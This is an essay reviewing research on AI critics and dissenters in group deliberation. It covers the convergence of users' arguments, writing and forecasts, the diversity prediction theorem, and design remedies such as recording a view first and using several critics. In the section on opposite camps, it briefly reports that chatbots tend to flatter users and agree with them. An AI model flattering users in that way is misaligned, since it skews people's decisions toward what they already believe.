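Nemeth found that sincere dissenters made people think more openly than devil's advocates did. An AI dissenter seems closer to a devil's advocate, because it objects on instruction and would argue the opposite case if asked. When a junior employee objects despite the social risk, the group might infer that the employee has a serious reason to disagree. The group can't infer this from an AI's objection, because the AI takes no such risk.

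An AI has no visible stake in a group's decision. People might suspect that a colleague opposes a new bus route because it would pass her house, but they have no such reason to suspect a chatbot. This could make the AI seem impartial, or make its objections seem like a formality.

In Nemeth's research, devil's advocates did worse than sincere dissenters even when they made the same arguments. Chiang and colleagues hoped that a language model would argue more convincingly than a human devil's advocate. But if the assigned role was the cause, a model that argues better will have the same problem.

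The seniors' remarks are the most direct evidence that people discount an AI's dissent. In the groups with secret messages, some of the AI's objections were a junior colleague's sincere opinions, but seniors felt free to ignore them because they seemed to come from a machine. However, the experiment didn't test whether seniors would also have ignored the same words from the junior herself.

ArgumentBot provides the best evidence on the other side. Telling people that Alex was an AI made no detectable difference to how many arguments they made. When the researchers didn't mention AI, Alex had more effect as a moderator than as an apparent member of the group. That is a little surprising if people discount those whose job is to speak, but the moderator's messages were highlighted in orange, which may have been enough to get them noticed. Gallegos and colleagues also found that labels made little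 difference to how persuasive a message was.

These results may not conflict, because the participants had different things to lose. ArgumentBot offered another point to consider, which a participant could take up without admitting that she was wrong. The readers in the study by Gallegos and colleagues were alone, whereas the seniors had already taken a position in front of their peers and would have had to disagree with them to accept the objection. Who raises an objection may matter more when accepting it means disagreeing with one's peers.

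An AI's dissent may not need to be authentic to help someone who already has doubts. It breaks the unanimity that Nemeth sees as the source of a majority's power, even if nobody believes the disagreement is sincere. This is consistent with the juniors feeling less alone with the devil's advocate, and with Greitemeyer and colleagues' finding that real disagreement and a devil's advocate can work together. If this is how an AI dissenter helps, it will do little for a group in which everyone sincerely agrees.

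An experiment could settle much of this by keeping the dissenter the same and changing only what the group believes about it. The groups would work on a hidden profile in which all the members start out preferring the same wrong option. A language model would write every dissenter's messages, with the same instructions and information, but the researchers would introduce it in one of four ways:

| What members believe about the dissenter | What the comparison with the row above would show |
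|---|---|
| A person who disagrees with them | (starting point) |
| A person whom the organisers asked to disagree | Whether being assigned to object weakens a person's dissent |
| An AI that the organisers told to disagree | Whether an AI has less influence than a person in the same role |
| An AI that studied the evidence and reached its own conclusion | Whether an AI has more influence when nobody told it to object |

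The researchers would count the private facts that members share, the new points they raise and the correct decisions they reach. In some groups, the AI dissenter should argue for the best option, and in others for a wrong option that the group doesn't already favor. Otherwise, a dissenter that people simply obey would look as good as one that makes them think.

The experiment would need about 400 groups, 100 for each of the four descriptions, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct decisions from 10% to 25% between any two of them. That is more than the 281 groups in the MIT and Microsoft experiment, but still practical. The researchers would also have to deceive some participants about whether they were talking to a person, as Vuk and colleagues did when they introduced their bot simply as Alex.

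## Whether users' arguments converge, and what that costs

People who consult a model privately can't see when others are reading the same objections, as everyone can in a meeting with an AI dissenter. Suppose Ben and Chloe, two of the people writing to Marta's newspaper, both want free buses. Ben expects fewer cars and cleaner air, while Chloe thinks fares cost too much to collect. Each asks a model to criticise a draft and learns that most riders care more about how often buses come than about the price. Both find this convincing and end up arguing that the city should run more buses before it cuts fares. Because they have never met, the newspaper's readers may take their agreement for two independent judgments.

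### From shared objections to shared conclusions

AI critique would have to work in four steps to make a large population's arguments converge. Researchers have studied the steps separately, so the strength of the whole chain is a matter of inference:

| Step | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|
| Models give different people similar objections | How often AI reviews of the same paper overlap, but not how often users with different drafts get the same objection |
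| People accept the same objections | How often a person yields to an objection, but not whether different people yield to the same ones |
| They make similar changes | How models revise essays, but not how alike people's own revisions become after AI critique |
| They reach similar conclusions | Choices people make after talking to AI, and positions they take in essays written with it |

Users' arguments can converge much less than the similarity of the AI's objections would suggest. In the trial by Thakkar and colleagues, reviewers revised about 27% of the reviews that received AI comments, and those who revised adopted about two-thirds of the comments. Any one comment had roughly an 18% chance of changing a review. If two people received the same comment and decided independently, both would act on it about 3% of the time (0.18 × 0.18). In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, where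 an AI consultant argued its case for three rounds, people gave up a wrong answer 75% of the time. Two such people deciding independently would both change their minds 56% of the time. The true figures are probably higher in both cases, because an objection that convinces one person is more likely to convince another.

### Opposite camps that move closer

The most direct evidence on the last step comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). The researchers gave about 1,500 Americans ten tasks each from a set of 30, such as sharing money with a stranger, investing savings or estimating a tax bill. Participants first said which way they were leaning. For each task, the researchers then randomly assigned them to decide straight away, to talk to an ordinary chatbot for about three minutes, or to talk to one instructed to support their leaning.

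Without AI, the average choices of people who leaned in opposite directions were 1.03 standard deviations apart. The ordinary chatbot reduced this gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. But 82% of the 249 researchers who predicted the result had expected the gap to grow, because chatbots tend to flatter users and agree with them. This chatbot did so too, and 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the user's leaning, yet people still moved towards the other side.

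An AI critic would raise mostly opposing considerations. Across the tasks and both versions of the chatbot, each 10-point increase in the share of opposing considerations was associated with about 0.11 standard deviations more convergence. A critic might therefore bring opposite camps much closer together, although the experiment didn't include a critic.

Some of the convergence was an improvement, since the ordinary chatbot made people more accurate on tasks with a right answer (by 0.12 standard deviations). Tasks like sharing money with a stranger have no right answer, so convergence on them can't be judged by accuracy. The measure of convergence compares the averages of two camps, so it can't show whether people within a camp became more alike or had the same reasons for their choices.

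### Neutral essays about money and happiness

Abdulhai and colleagues also compared the positions people took in their trial, in which only some writers had access to a model. GPT-4o classified each essay as arguing that money leads to happiness, arguing that it doesn't, or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users of the model than among people without it. This is a relative increase, so if 40 in every 100 people without the model wrote neutral essays, about 68 in every 100 heavy users would.

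The light users went to the model mostly for advice or information, and their essays resembled those of the group without AI. They also rated their work about as creative and as true to their own voice as that group did. Heavy users rated theirs lower on both counts but were just as satisfied with them, so they would not have known from their satisfaction that anything was missing.

The writers chose how heavily to use the model, so the difference between light and heavy users doesn't show that asking for advice is harmless or that only letting a model write makes people converge. Someone with no firm view about money has a reason to write a neutral essay and also a reason to let a model write it. If most undecided people did both, heavy users would produce more neutral essays even if the model changed no one's position. Comparing everyone who had access with everyone who didn't would avoid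 this problem, because the researchers assigned access at random.

The evidence about light users is also fairly weak. It rests mainly on a two-dimensional map of the essays' overall meaning, which could easily miss that several writers answered the same objection. One difference from the control group was that light users cited expert opinion, which people writing without AI rarely did.

### When the model makes the changes

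Abdulhai and colleagues found that when models revised the self-driving car essays in response to an expert's comments, they pushed them in a common direction. The revised essays ended up in a region of the researchers' map of meaning that contained no human-written essays.

On this topic, the shift was towards supporting self-driving cars. One student had concluded that America might not be ready for them. Claude Haiku, told to correct only the grammar, added that this was true only until the country could introduce them efficiently and enjoy their advantages. The shifts were larger when the models didn't have the expert's comments, so specific human criticism seems to reduce them without eliminating them.

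Inoshita and colleagues had GPT-5-mini rewrite 1,375 student essays about car-free cities and the US electoral college. It rewrote each essay three times with different instructions. GPT-5 then scored the originals and the new versions from 1 to 5 on several qualities. The variance of the scores, which measures how much the essays differed from one another, changed as follows:

| Quality | Improve the essay | Strengthen the argument and add counterarguments | Rewrite it freely |
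|---|---|---|---|
| Logical connections | −78% | −68% | −69% |
| Departure from standard structure | −36% | −29% | −52% |
| Depth of argument | −47% | +89% | −52% |
| Number and integration of viewpoints | +30% | +4% | +46% |

The largest fall in variety is the least worrying, because it came from badly connected essays catching up with the better ones. When the model simply improved the essays, the third with the weakest logical connections rose from an average of 2.09 to 4.07, while the strongest third rose from 3.49 to 4.12.

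The increase in the last row is weaker evidence against convergence than it appears. The students' essays averaged only 1.62 for viewpoints on a scale that starts at 1, so the scores had more room to vary once the average rose. The scores also don't measure whether essays make the same arguments. Two essays that each score 3 for viewpoints may discuss different ones, and a thousand essays could vary in depth while all making the same point.

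The result for depth of argument shows that instructions matter. The request for counterarguments is the closest of the three to critique, but the model wrote the counterarguments, and no student decided which of them deserved an answer.

### The average effect across studies

In *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (2026), de Rooij and Biskjaer combined 61 effect sizes from 19 studies that compared people working with generative AI to people working alone. Ideas, designs and texts were more alike with AI, a small but statistically significant effect. Their conference paper, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports the effect as d = 0.33. At that size, the average AI-assisted piece would be more similar to the rest of its group than about 63% of unassisted pieces are to theirs.

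*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) had estimated a much larger loss of diversity, about 0.86 on a similar scale, but from only four studies. The average depends a lot on which studies are included.

Dolan (2026) explains in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that the effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as improving public transport. It was weaker for open-ended exercises, such as listing uses for a paperclip. An argument about bus fares is more like the transport problem.

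De Rooij and Biskjaer also found signs that people's ideas remain more alike after they stop using AI. If so, an AI critic could influence arguments that its users later write alone. But few studies have tested this, and the researchers call the evidence preliminary.

These averages cover everything people create with AI, from borrowing an idea to accepting a finished text, so they are a poor guide to the effect of critique alone. Nguyen and colleagues found that people's scientific hypotheses became more varied when a model supplied ideas and people did the writing, so a particular way of working can have the opposite effect from the average.

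### Whether thought is narrowing or only its wording

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) argue in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* that the convergence goes well beyond finished texts, and that AI is narrowing people's language, perspectives and ways of reasoning.

When models polish people's writing, they remove some of the features that reveal the author's personality, politics or age. When models answer surveys about values, their answers vary less than people's and resemble those of rich Western societies. People who write with a model set up to praise or criticise social media tend to adopt the model's position, and their opinions shift in a later survey. People who use ChatGPT to help generate ideas produce ideas that are more detailed but also more alike.

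Sourati and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. Models tend to produce common phrases and framings, people pick these up and use them in what they publish, and developers train new models on that writing. Each round could make these phrases and framings more common.

The evidence that AI makes users think alike is weaker than the evidence that it makes them write alike. Research on polishing measures texts and research on surveys measures models, so neither measures how users reason. The experiment on social media shows that a model can change its users' opinions, but the researchers had instructed that model to take a side. Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet followed people for long enough to see how sustained reliance on AI changes the way they reason. They also accept that diversity has drawbacks, because people who think very differently find it harder to coordinate.

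Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, objects that people can express different ideas in similar words. He tested this on computer code, where wording and ideas are easier to separate than in prose. He compared 61,565 programs that people submitted between 2019 and mid-2026 to 285 machine-learning contests on the website Kaggle. Everyone in a contest works on the same problem. One of his measures compares the text of the programs, and the other uses a model that places programs close together when they do similar things.

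The paper's title refers to the number 42. Programs that use random numbers often start from a fixed "seed" to make their results reproducible, and programmers generally consider the choice of seed unimportant. Many choose 42 because of a joke in Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Before ChatGPT appeared, the share of seeded programs that used 42 was growing by about 0.3 percentage points a month. Burtch's regression implies that this monthly growth then increased by 0.92 points, to about 1.2 points. The share reached 91.9% in May 2026.

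More generally, programs in the same contest became more alike in their wording after ChatGPT's release, including their variable names and their code for loading and plotting data. Burtch found no significant change in their approaches, such as the choice of machine-learning algorithm. His explanation is that programmers tell the AI which method they want and leave the details to it, so only the details converge on the model's defaults.

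His evidence on approaches is mixed. The average difference between approaches fell by an estimated 0.0007 a month relative to its earlier trend, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.0021 to a rise of 0.0006. The decline could therefore be as large as the 0.0017 he found for wording. A second measure, which estimates how many independent ways the programs in a contest differ, supports him better. It fell clearly for wording and, if anything, rose slightly for approach.

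However, in contests with more AI-written code, entries were somewhat more similar in approach as well as more similar in wording. For a 10-point increase in the share of AI-written code, the average difference between entries fell by 0.009 for approach and 0.017 for wording. Kaggle also ranks its contestants, which gives them a reason to look for methods others have missed, while people writing to a newspaper have less to gain from being different.

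Marta chooses her own thesis, but when she asks a model what is wrong with her essay, she delegates the choice of which weaknesses matter. If Burtch is right about delegation, people who use AI critics would still start from varied positions but would worry about the same few objections. *Argument Collapse* found that different models favour the same main arguments, which makes this more plausible.

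### How better members can make a worse group

The harm from convergence is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose the three members of a transport committee each estimate how much bus use would rise if the city abolished fares, and the true answer is 50%. Their estimates are 30%, 50% and 76%. Each then asks a model to criticise the estimate. All three read in the model's replies that similar cities saw rises of about 40%, and they change their estimates to 42%, 40% and 44%.

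| | Before the critic | After the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate | 52 | 42 |
| Average squared error of the members | 358.7 | 66.7 |
| Variance of the estimates | 354.7 | 2.7 |
| Squared error of the average estimate | 4 | 64 |

Two of the three members are now much closer to the truth, and the average squared error has fallen by more than 80%. But the committee's average is now 8 points off, up from 2. At first, one member was 20 points too low and another was 26 too high, so their errors nearly cancelled out, but now all three are too low.

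The last three rows of the table are linked. Call the true value t, a member's estimate x and the average of all the estimates m. A member's error has two parts:

x − t = (x − m) + (m − t)

Squaring both sides gives:

(x − t)² = (x − m)² + 2(x − m)(m − t) + (m − t)²

The next step is to average this over all the members. The middle term disappears, because the differences between the estimates and their own average add up to zero. The average of (x − m)² is the variance, so:

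squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − variance

Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby published this result for groups of neural networks in 1995. The social scientist Scott Page later popularised it as the diversity prediction theorem.

A shared critic therefore makes a group's average less accurate whenever it reduces the variance by more than it reduces the members' average squared error. In this example, the variance fell by 352 and the members' average squared error fell by 292, so the committee's squared error rose by 60.

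The outcome depends on how accurate the critic is. If all three members had copied the model's figure of 40, the squared error would have been 100 for each of them and for the committee. That is much lower than the members' original average of 359 but much higher than the committee's original 4. A critic can be more accurate than most of its users but less accurate than all of them combined. Users would then be right to trust it as individuals, but the group would become less accurate.

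The effect also depends on how far people move. If each member had moved a tenth of the way from their original estimate toward the model's figure of 40, the average would have shifted from 52 to 50.8 and been more accurate. If each had moved halfway, the average would have been 46. A small shift would have helped here because the members' average was too high and the model's figure was too low.

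### When variety is worth keeping

This arithmetic applies when a group takes a simple average of numerical estimates. Votes follow different rules, but shared mistakes can hurt them too. If three people follow the same source and always agree, their majority is right no more often than any one of them.

Nobody can average five letters about bus fares, so the equation can't measure how much a newspaper's readers lose when Ben drops his point about air quality. In one respect the loss is worse than with numbers, because no later calculation can recover an argument that nobody makes.

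Errors cancel when people are wrong in different directions, but variance is not valuable in itself. If the committee members added random errors to their estimates, the variance would tend to rise, but their individual errors would rise at least as much, so the average would not improve. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) distinguishes a crowd whose errors are only weakly correlated from one whose estimates are merely spread out.

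A less accurate person can therefore be more useful to a group. Suppose the committee, whose estimates are now 42, 40 and 44, can add a fourth member. Someone who says 43 is 7 points off, but the average stays at about 42. Someone who says 70 is 20 points off, further than anyone else, but raises the average to 49. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of research on AI forecasting, makes the same point about models.

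Convergence on the right answer is a gain. If the model had told the committee about cities where bus use rose by 50%, the members might have settled on 49, 50 and 51. They would have lost nearly all their variety, but they would no longer have needed it. However, agreement alone doesn't show whether they have settled on the right number, 50, or a wrong one, such as 42. Agreement is normally a reason for confidence, but a weaker one when everyone has consulted the same critic.

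### Forecasters who consult AI

Researchers can test these ideas on forecasts, because the right answers eventually become known. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024) reports an experiment in which 991 people answered six questions about the near future, such as how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe across the Mediterranean in December 2023. Some had a GPT-4-Turbo assistant instructed to forecast carefully. Others had a version instructed to be overconfident and ignore base rates (how often similar events have happened before). A control group had a weaker model that gave no forecasts.

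Both forecasting assistants made individuals more accurate. The average error was 0.68 with the careful one and 0.64 with the biased one, compared with 0.89 in the control group. The researchers also calculated the error of each group's median forecast, which they expected to be higher with AI. It was 0.52 with the careful assistant, 0.41 with the biased one and 0.55 in the control group, so the planned analysis did not show that AI made the groups' median forecasts less accurate.

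One question had an outsized effect on these results. It asked about bitcoin's hash rate, a measure of computing power, and some participants may have confused it with bitcoin's price. The picture changes when the researchers leave it out:

| Assistant | Average individual error | Error of the median forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Gave no forecasts | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| Careful | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Biased | 0.47 | 0.28 |

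With the biased assistant, individuals were more accurate but the crowd was less accurate, as in the transport committee. When the researchers asked this assistant for its own forecasts, all six were too high, so it was probably pushing people in the same direction. The careful assistant improved both individual and crowd accuracy. But the researchers hadn't planned this analysis, and five questions are too few to be conclusive. They conclude that AI help doesn't consistently reduce the accuracy of crowds.

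In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for the same danger outside the laboratory. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro concludes that the three are in effect a single forecaster with some noise.

That correlation of 0.77 can't show on its own that the models share the same misconceptions, because every forecaster's error on a question contains the same outcome. Spiro defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Suppose half the questions turn out yes, and two people pick their probabilities completely at random between 0 and 1. The outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and the random forecasts have a variance of 0.083, so their errors have a correlation of 0.25/0.333,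 or 0.75.

Spiro also checked whether the Metaculus crowd had moved towards the models' forecasts after ChatGPT's release. On 179 questions open both before and after it, there was no clear movement beyond what a general shift towards the truth would explain. But the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. Its "after" forecasts also came from the beginning of February 2023, when ChatGPT was about two months old, so the result is weak evidence about what forecasters do now.

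In the study, the Metaculus crowd had a Brier score of 0.084 on these questions, where lower is better, and the models scored between 0.161 and 0.183. If the typical forecaster on the site scored worse than the models, following the models would have made that forecaster more accurate but pulled the crowd towards less accurate forecasts. Newer models may have closed the gap, in which case the crowd would benefit too.

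*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024) tested influence in the other direction, from people to models. Two models made forecasts, saw the median forecast of a human crowd and then revised their own. The revisions improved their accuracy by 17% to 28%, but averaging the human and machine forecasts gave better results. Combining separate judgments from people and models can therefore work better than having one revise its judgment after seeing the other's. If everyone in a crowd consults the model before forecasting, there are no separate human forecasts to average.

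## Interaction designs that keep critique useful

People can protect their independent judgments by writing them down before they consult a model. This is one of six design choices that might let someone like Marta learn from an AI critic without deferring to it or ending up with everyone else's argument. Researchers have tested most of the six for accuracy or quality, but fewer for variety across people:

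| Design | Tested for accuracy or quality? | Tested for variety across people? |
|---|---|---|
| Record your own view first | Yes, with mixed results | No |
| Ask questions instead of giving verdicts | Yes, with mixed results | One small, inconclusive test |
| Allow comments but forbid rewriting | Mostly in comparison with no AI | Yes: some convergence, but less than with rewriting |
| Show the case for both sides | Yes: people keep more right answers | No |
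| Use several critics with different roles | Yes: no clear gain over one critic | Yes: promising |
| Make each objection cite something checkable, and let a person filter the list | Only the parts, not the combination | No |

### Recording a view first

If Marta writes down her opinion and her reasons before asking for objections, the model can't influence how she first reads the evidence. In an experiment in *Bias by Necessity* (2026), people estimated a number after reading background information, and an anchoring number had less pull on their estimates when they saw it after the background instead of before. When the anchor came first, their estimates were 51% as far from it as the true value was. When the anchor came second, their estimates were 68% as far from it, so it still had some pull.

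Cognitive forcing functions, an idea from medicine and aviation, are features that make people think before they accept advice. The best-known test with AI is *To Trust or to Think* (2021), in which 199 people looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions that were right 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. The forcing designs included making people answer first or wait for the suggestion.

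| | No AI | Immediate suggestion | Forcing design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. It made no difference to overall accuracy. The figures imply that when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without, so they lost about as much by resisting good suggestions as they gained by resisting bad ones. People rated the forcing designs as more complex. Those who liked or trusted a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong.

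More recent research suggests that the benefit depends on having enough time. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, gave 393 people a set of documents about a civic problem and asked them to write a short essay justifying a decision. People had either 10 or 30 minutes, and could use a GPT-4o chatbot at different points:

| Access to the chatbot | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | Arguments, 30 minutes | One-sidedness, 30 minutes |
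|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.80 | 4.51 | 4.56 | 3.79 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 4.42 | 3.34 |
| Last third of the time | 1.86 | 5.77 | 5.25 | 3.42 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | 5.12 | 4.41 |

With 30 minutes, people who began alone scored about a point higher than people who had the chatbot from the start. No comparison between two groups was conclusive on its own, but the reversal between the 10-minute and 30-minute conditions was clear. The last two columns are the best evidence for thinking first. People who got the chatbot late made as many arguments as people who never had it, and wrote less one-sided essays. People with continuous access also wrote less one-sided essays than those without AI, but they made fewer arguments.

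When people had only 10 minutes, late access to the chatbot gave the worst results, so someone who needs an answer quickly may do better to consult the model immediately. The chatbot answered questions about the documents and didn't act as a critic. Zhi and colleagues also counted each person's arguments without checking whether different people made the same ones.

Forcing can also fail altogether. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, and three forcing designs did not reduce bias from AI recommendations. The designs did least for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may need help most.

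People should be able to answer "unsure" when they record a first judgment. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments in which just having access to AI advice almost stopped people from admitting that they didn't know, even though the advice was usually wrong. If Marta has no view on bus frequency and doesn't record that, she may later mistake the model's view for one she already held.

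### Asking questions instead of giving verdicts

When AI feedback is a question, such as "How do you know that price keeps people off the buses?", Marta has no conclusion to copy. She has to find the reason herself or notice that she doesn't have one. *Thinking Is Not Writing* (Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Danry and colleagues in which people identified flawed statements more accurately when AI feedback was phrased as a question than when it explained the flaw.

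Favero and colleagues tested a chatbot that questions students about their essays, with 65 secondary-school students in Switzerland. Half used this chatbot, MAIKE, which looks for weak points in an essay, picks one and asks about it. The rest used a general tutoring chatbot built on the same small model. About 56% of students' messages to MAIKE were about the ideas in their essays, compared with 44% for the other chatbot. But teachers scored the final draft higher than the first for similar shares of both groups, 40% of MAIKE users and 41% of the others. The soundness of the reasoning improved for 5 of 30 MAIKE users and 11 of 32 others, a difference that could be due to chance.

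Each quality had only three possible marks, so the scoring was too coarse to detect small gains. MAIKE users who more often discussed an idea and then made a substantial edit improved more (a correlation of 0.49), while the other group showed no such pattern. This may be because more able students both revise this way more often and improve more. Still, it's plausible that a good question helps an essay only if the writer uses her answer to revise it.

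The choice of question may matter too. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI-written plans and drafts, some with a planted error. One group had to say what the AI had assumed in a step of its plan, another had to say what would happen if an important step changed, a third answered both questions, and a fourth answered neither. The group that identified assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than the "what if" group, but neither differed clearly from the group with no question. Users found the "what if" question more helpful, although it gave the worst results.

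Ghosh and colleagues also report a statistical model in which the assumptions question appears to make people less accurate. In that model, people also do better on tasks with planted errors, whereas in the raw results they do worse. The model's outcome may therefore have been reversed by mistake.

Von Davier and colleagues speculate that questions work better when they draw on knowledge of a particular field, as ArtBot's and Privy's do, than when they just ask "Why?". Thirteen people tried ArtBot and twelve tried the AI version of Privy, but nobody tried a version with generic questions. Some people with expertise found the questions condescending or redundant, while some novices deferred too much to the systems. Herrmann makes a related point by defining an AI sparring partner as one that matches the user's skill level.

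*It makes you think* (2025), which used short critiques rather than questions, is the only study that tested whether people's choices stayed varied. Twenty-four people used AI to shortlist either charities for a grant or films for a family evening. Half of them saw a critique beside each of the AI's criteria, such as a warning that a detailed proposal won't necessarily succeed. On a scale where 1 means identical lists, the median similarity between two people's charity lists was 0.30 with critiques and 0.47 without. For films, it was 0.55 and 0.77. Everyone who saw critiques started with the same ones, so this is weak evidence that shared criticism doesn't always make people choose alike. But each group had only six people, and the differences weren't statistically significant.

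Critique in the form of questions requires patience from users. MAIKE typically took 18 seconds to reply, compared with 4 for the other chatbot, and its users expressed confusion about twice as often. *Critical Inker* (2026) describes a prototype that questions specific links in a writer's reasoning, and reports that users sometimes felt they had already dealt with the point it raised.

Questions might also help people find flaws later without AI, but this is untested. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), conversations with AI corrected people's false beliefs but did not lastingly improve their ability to recognise misinformation. The paper suggests questioning as an alternative.

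### Allowing comments but forbidding rewriting

A model that can't edit a writer's draft can't replace sentences or change the conclusion without the writer noticing. The clearest comparison comes from advertising. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (Wan and Kalman, 2025) describes a study by Chen and Chan in which people used AI either to write advertisements or to review their own. The similarity between people's advertisements rose by 60% when the AI wrote them and by 32% when it reviewed them. A ban on rewriting may therefore prevent about half of the convergence, at least for short commercial texts.

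The writing experiment in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* also found that comments can make ideas more alike. Its 247 participants each wrote a short argumentative essay and a short creative one. Some had a single assistant, either Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2, which was told to offer suggestions rather than solutions in comments of up to 50 words. These participants' essays scored 0.33 points higher on a five-point scale than essays written without AI, but the average similarity between different people's ideas rose from 0.735 to 0.748. The increase was small but larger than chance would easily explain (p = 0.033).

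One reason is that a comment can supply content. A participant who asked for help organising the benefits of following the news received a list of arguments sorted into categories. To preserve variety, the rule may have to ban new arguments as well as new sentences. But that stricter ban would lower quality, because the critic couldn't mention the last bus to the industrial park to Marta.

The other drawback is that these designs require effort from the user. In the trial by Favero and colleagues, neither chatbot was supposed to write essay text, but some students asked for it anyway. Outside a classroom, they could have gone to another chatbot for it.

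### Showing the case for both sides

Marta could ask for the best reply to each objection and read the two together, since a list of objections alone doesn't show whether any of them has a good answer. In the debate experiments, people who heard both sides gave up far fewer right answers than people who heard a single consultant. Ghosh and colleagues also report that "contrastive explanations", which set out why an AI chose one option over a plausible alternative, have reduced overreliance.

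The drawback is that people also become slower to accept good advice, as Recchia and colleagues found when participants read arguments for both answers before talking to a model that was usually right. Marta would also have twice as much to read. If one model writes both cases, it may omit the same consideration from each. Nobody has tested whether people who read the same pair of cases produce more varied arguments than people who read only objections, or just split between two standard arguments.

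### Using several critics with different roles

Several AI critics could identify different problems, and their disagreements could remind people that any critic could be wrong. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* tested this in both mathematics and writing.

In the mathematics experiment, 315 people tried two problems, discussed each with AI characters for up to five minutes, and then solved two similar problems alone. One character was a tutor, and the other two played fellow students. Alice understood the concepts but made arithmetic mistakes, while Charlie calculated correctly but misapplied the concepts.

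| Help during the lesson | Correct answers on the later test |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Alice and Charlie | 48% |
| Tutor | 59% |
| Tutor, Alice and Charlie | 65% |

The tutor clearly helped, but the group without AI received no feedback at all. Adding Alice and Charlie to the tutor made a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.31). The researchers wanted about 600 valid participants, but nearly half of those they recruited failed the attention and authenticity checks.

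Participants rated Alice more harshly than Charlie on nearly every quality, perhaps because her arithmetic errors were easier to see than his conceptual ones. An AI critic whose mistakes are hard to spot may similarly get more trust than it deserves.

In the writing experiment, some people had two assistants, Claude and GPT-5.2, with different roles. For argumentative essays, one focused on counterarguments and persuasiveness and the other on logic and evidence. Essay quality was about the same as with one assistant, but the similarity between people's ideas was 0.737, almost the same as without AI. This is the best evidence so far that critics can improve individual work without narrowing a group's ideas.

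The difference in similarity between one assistant and two fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.065), so the result isn't conclusive. The measure also combined argumentative and creative essays, so the result for arguments alone may differ. Because the pair differed from the single assistant in both number and role, the experiment can't show which mattered.

People found a single assistant more helpful than the pair, and more of them felt overwhelmed or confused with two. The researchers had given ChatGPT the role of critic, and one participant complained that it "just kept suggesting counterarguments and more things to address". If people can choose, many may turn off the critic that keeps their ideas distinct. But people who had worked with the pair were more confident about writing alone afterwards than people who had worked with one assistant.

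In a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser, plot ideas from GPT-4 made people's short stories more creative but also more alike. All the ideas came from the same prompt. Wan and Kalman followed up by creating ten personas, such as a comedy lover from the Caribbean, and having GPT-4o write 30 plots as each one. On a similarity scale where 100 means identical, plots from Doshi and Hauser's prompt scored 91.0, compared with an average of 87.4 for plots from the same persona and 82.9 for plots from different personas.

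The personas may not account for all of the difference. Wan and Kalman asked each persona for its plots in a single request, which lets a model avoid repeating itself, but they ran Doshi and Hauser's prompt 30 separate times on a different model.

They then asked 97 people to write an eight-sentence story with no AI, with one AI plot idea available, or with up to five. The average similarity of a story to its group was 90.6 without AI, 90.1 with one idea and 90.2 with five, so the AI ideas didn't make the stories detectably more alike. One analysis found that a single idea made them more varied, but a more cautious one did not. The study was small and had only a 55% chance of detecting an effect of the size it observed. Even so, its results are hard to reconcile with increases in similarity as large as Doshi and Hauser's (0.9 points with one idea and 0.7 with five).

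The personas supplied ideas rather than criticism, and Wan and Kalman compared the stories' variety but not their quality. Their method would still be easy to adapt to criticism. They drew each writer's plots at random from the pool of 300, so two writers rarely saw the same ones. A newspaper could offer each letter writer two critics chosen at random from ten. If every writer consulted all ten, they might all receive much the same long list of criticisms.

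### Citing evidence and filtering objections

AI critique may be more useful when its claims are easy to check. Marta could check "The timetable shows the last bus leaving the industrial park at 7 p.m." in a minute, but "Research shows that free fares rarely help" would take her hours. *AI Watchdog* cites a set of five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. It also cites research showing that explanations can make people more willing to accept a wrong recommendation, and a citation that nobody checks could have the same effect.

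A person can also remove bad objections before others see them. Human reviewers who edited CriticGPT's comments on computer code raised fewer false alarms than the model did alone. Nobody has tested a critic of ordinary arguments that combines checkable citations with a human filter, but some systems have parts of this design. MAIKE quotes the student's own words in some of its questions. Critical Inker's questions are about particular logical links, though its judgments of whether a link was valid were right only 87% of the time.

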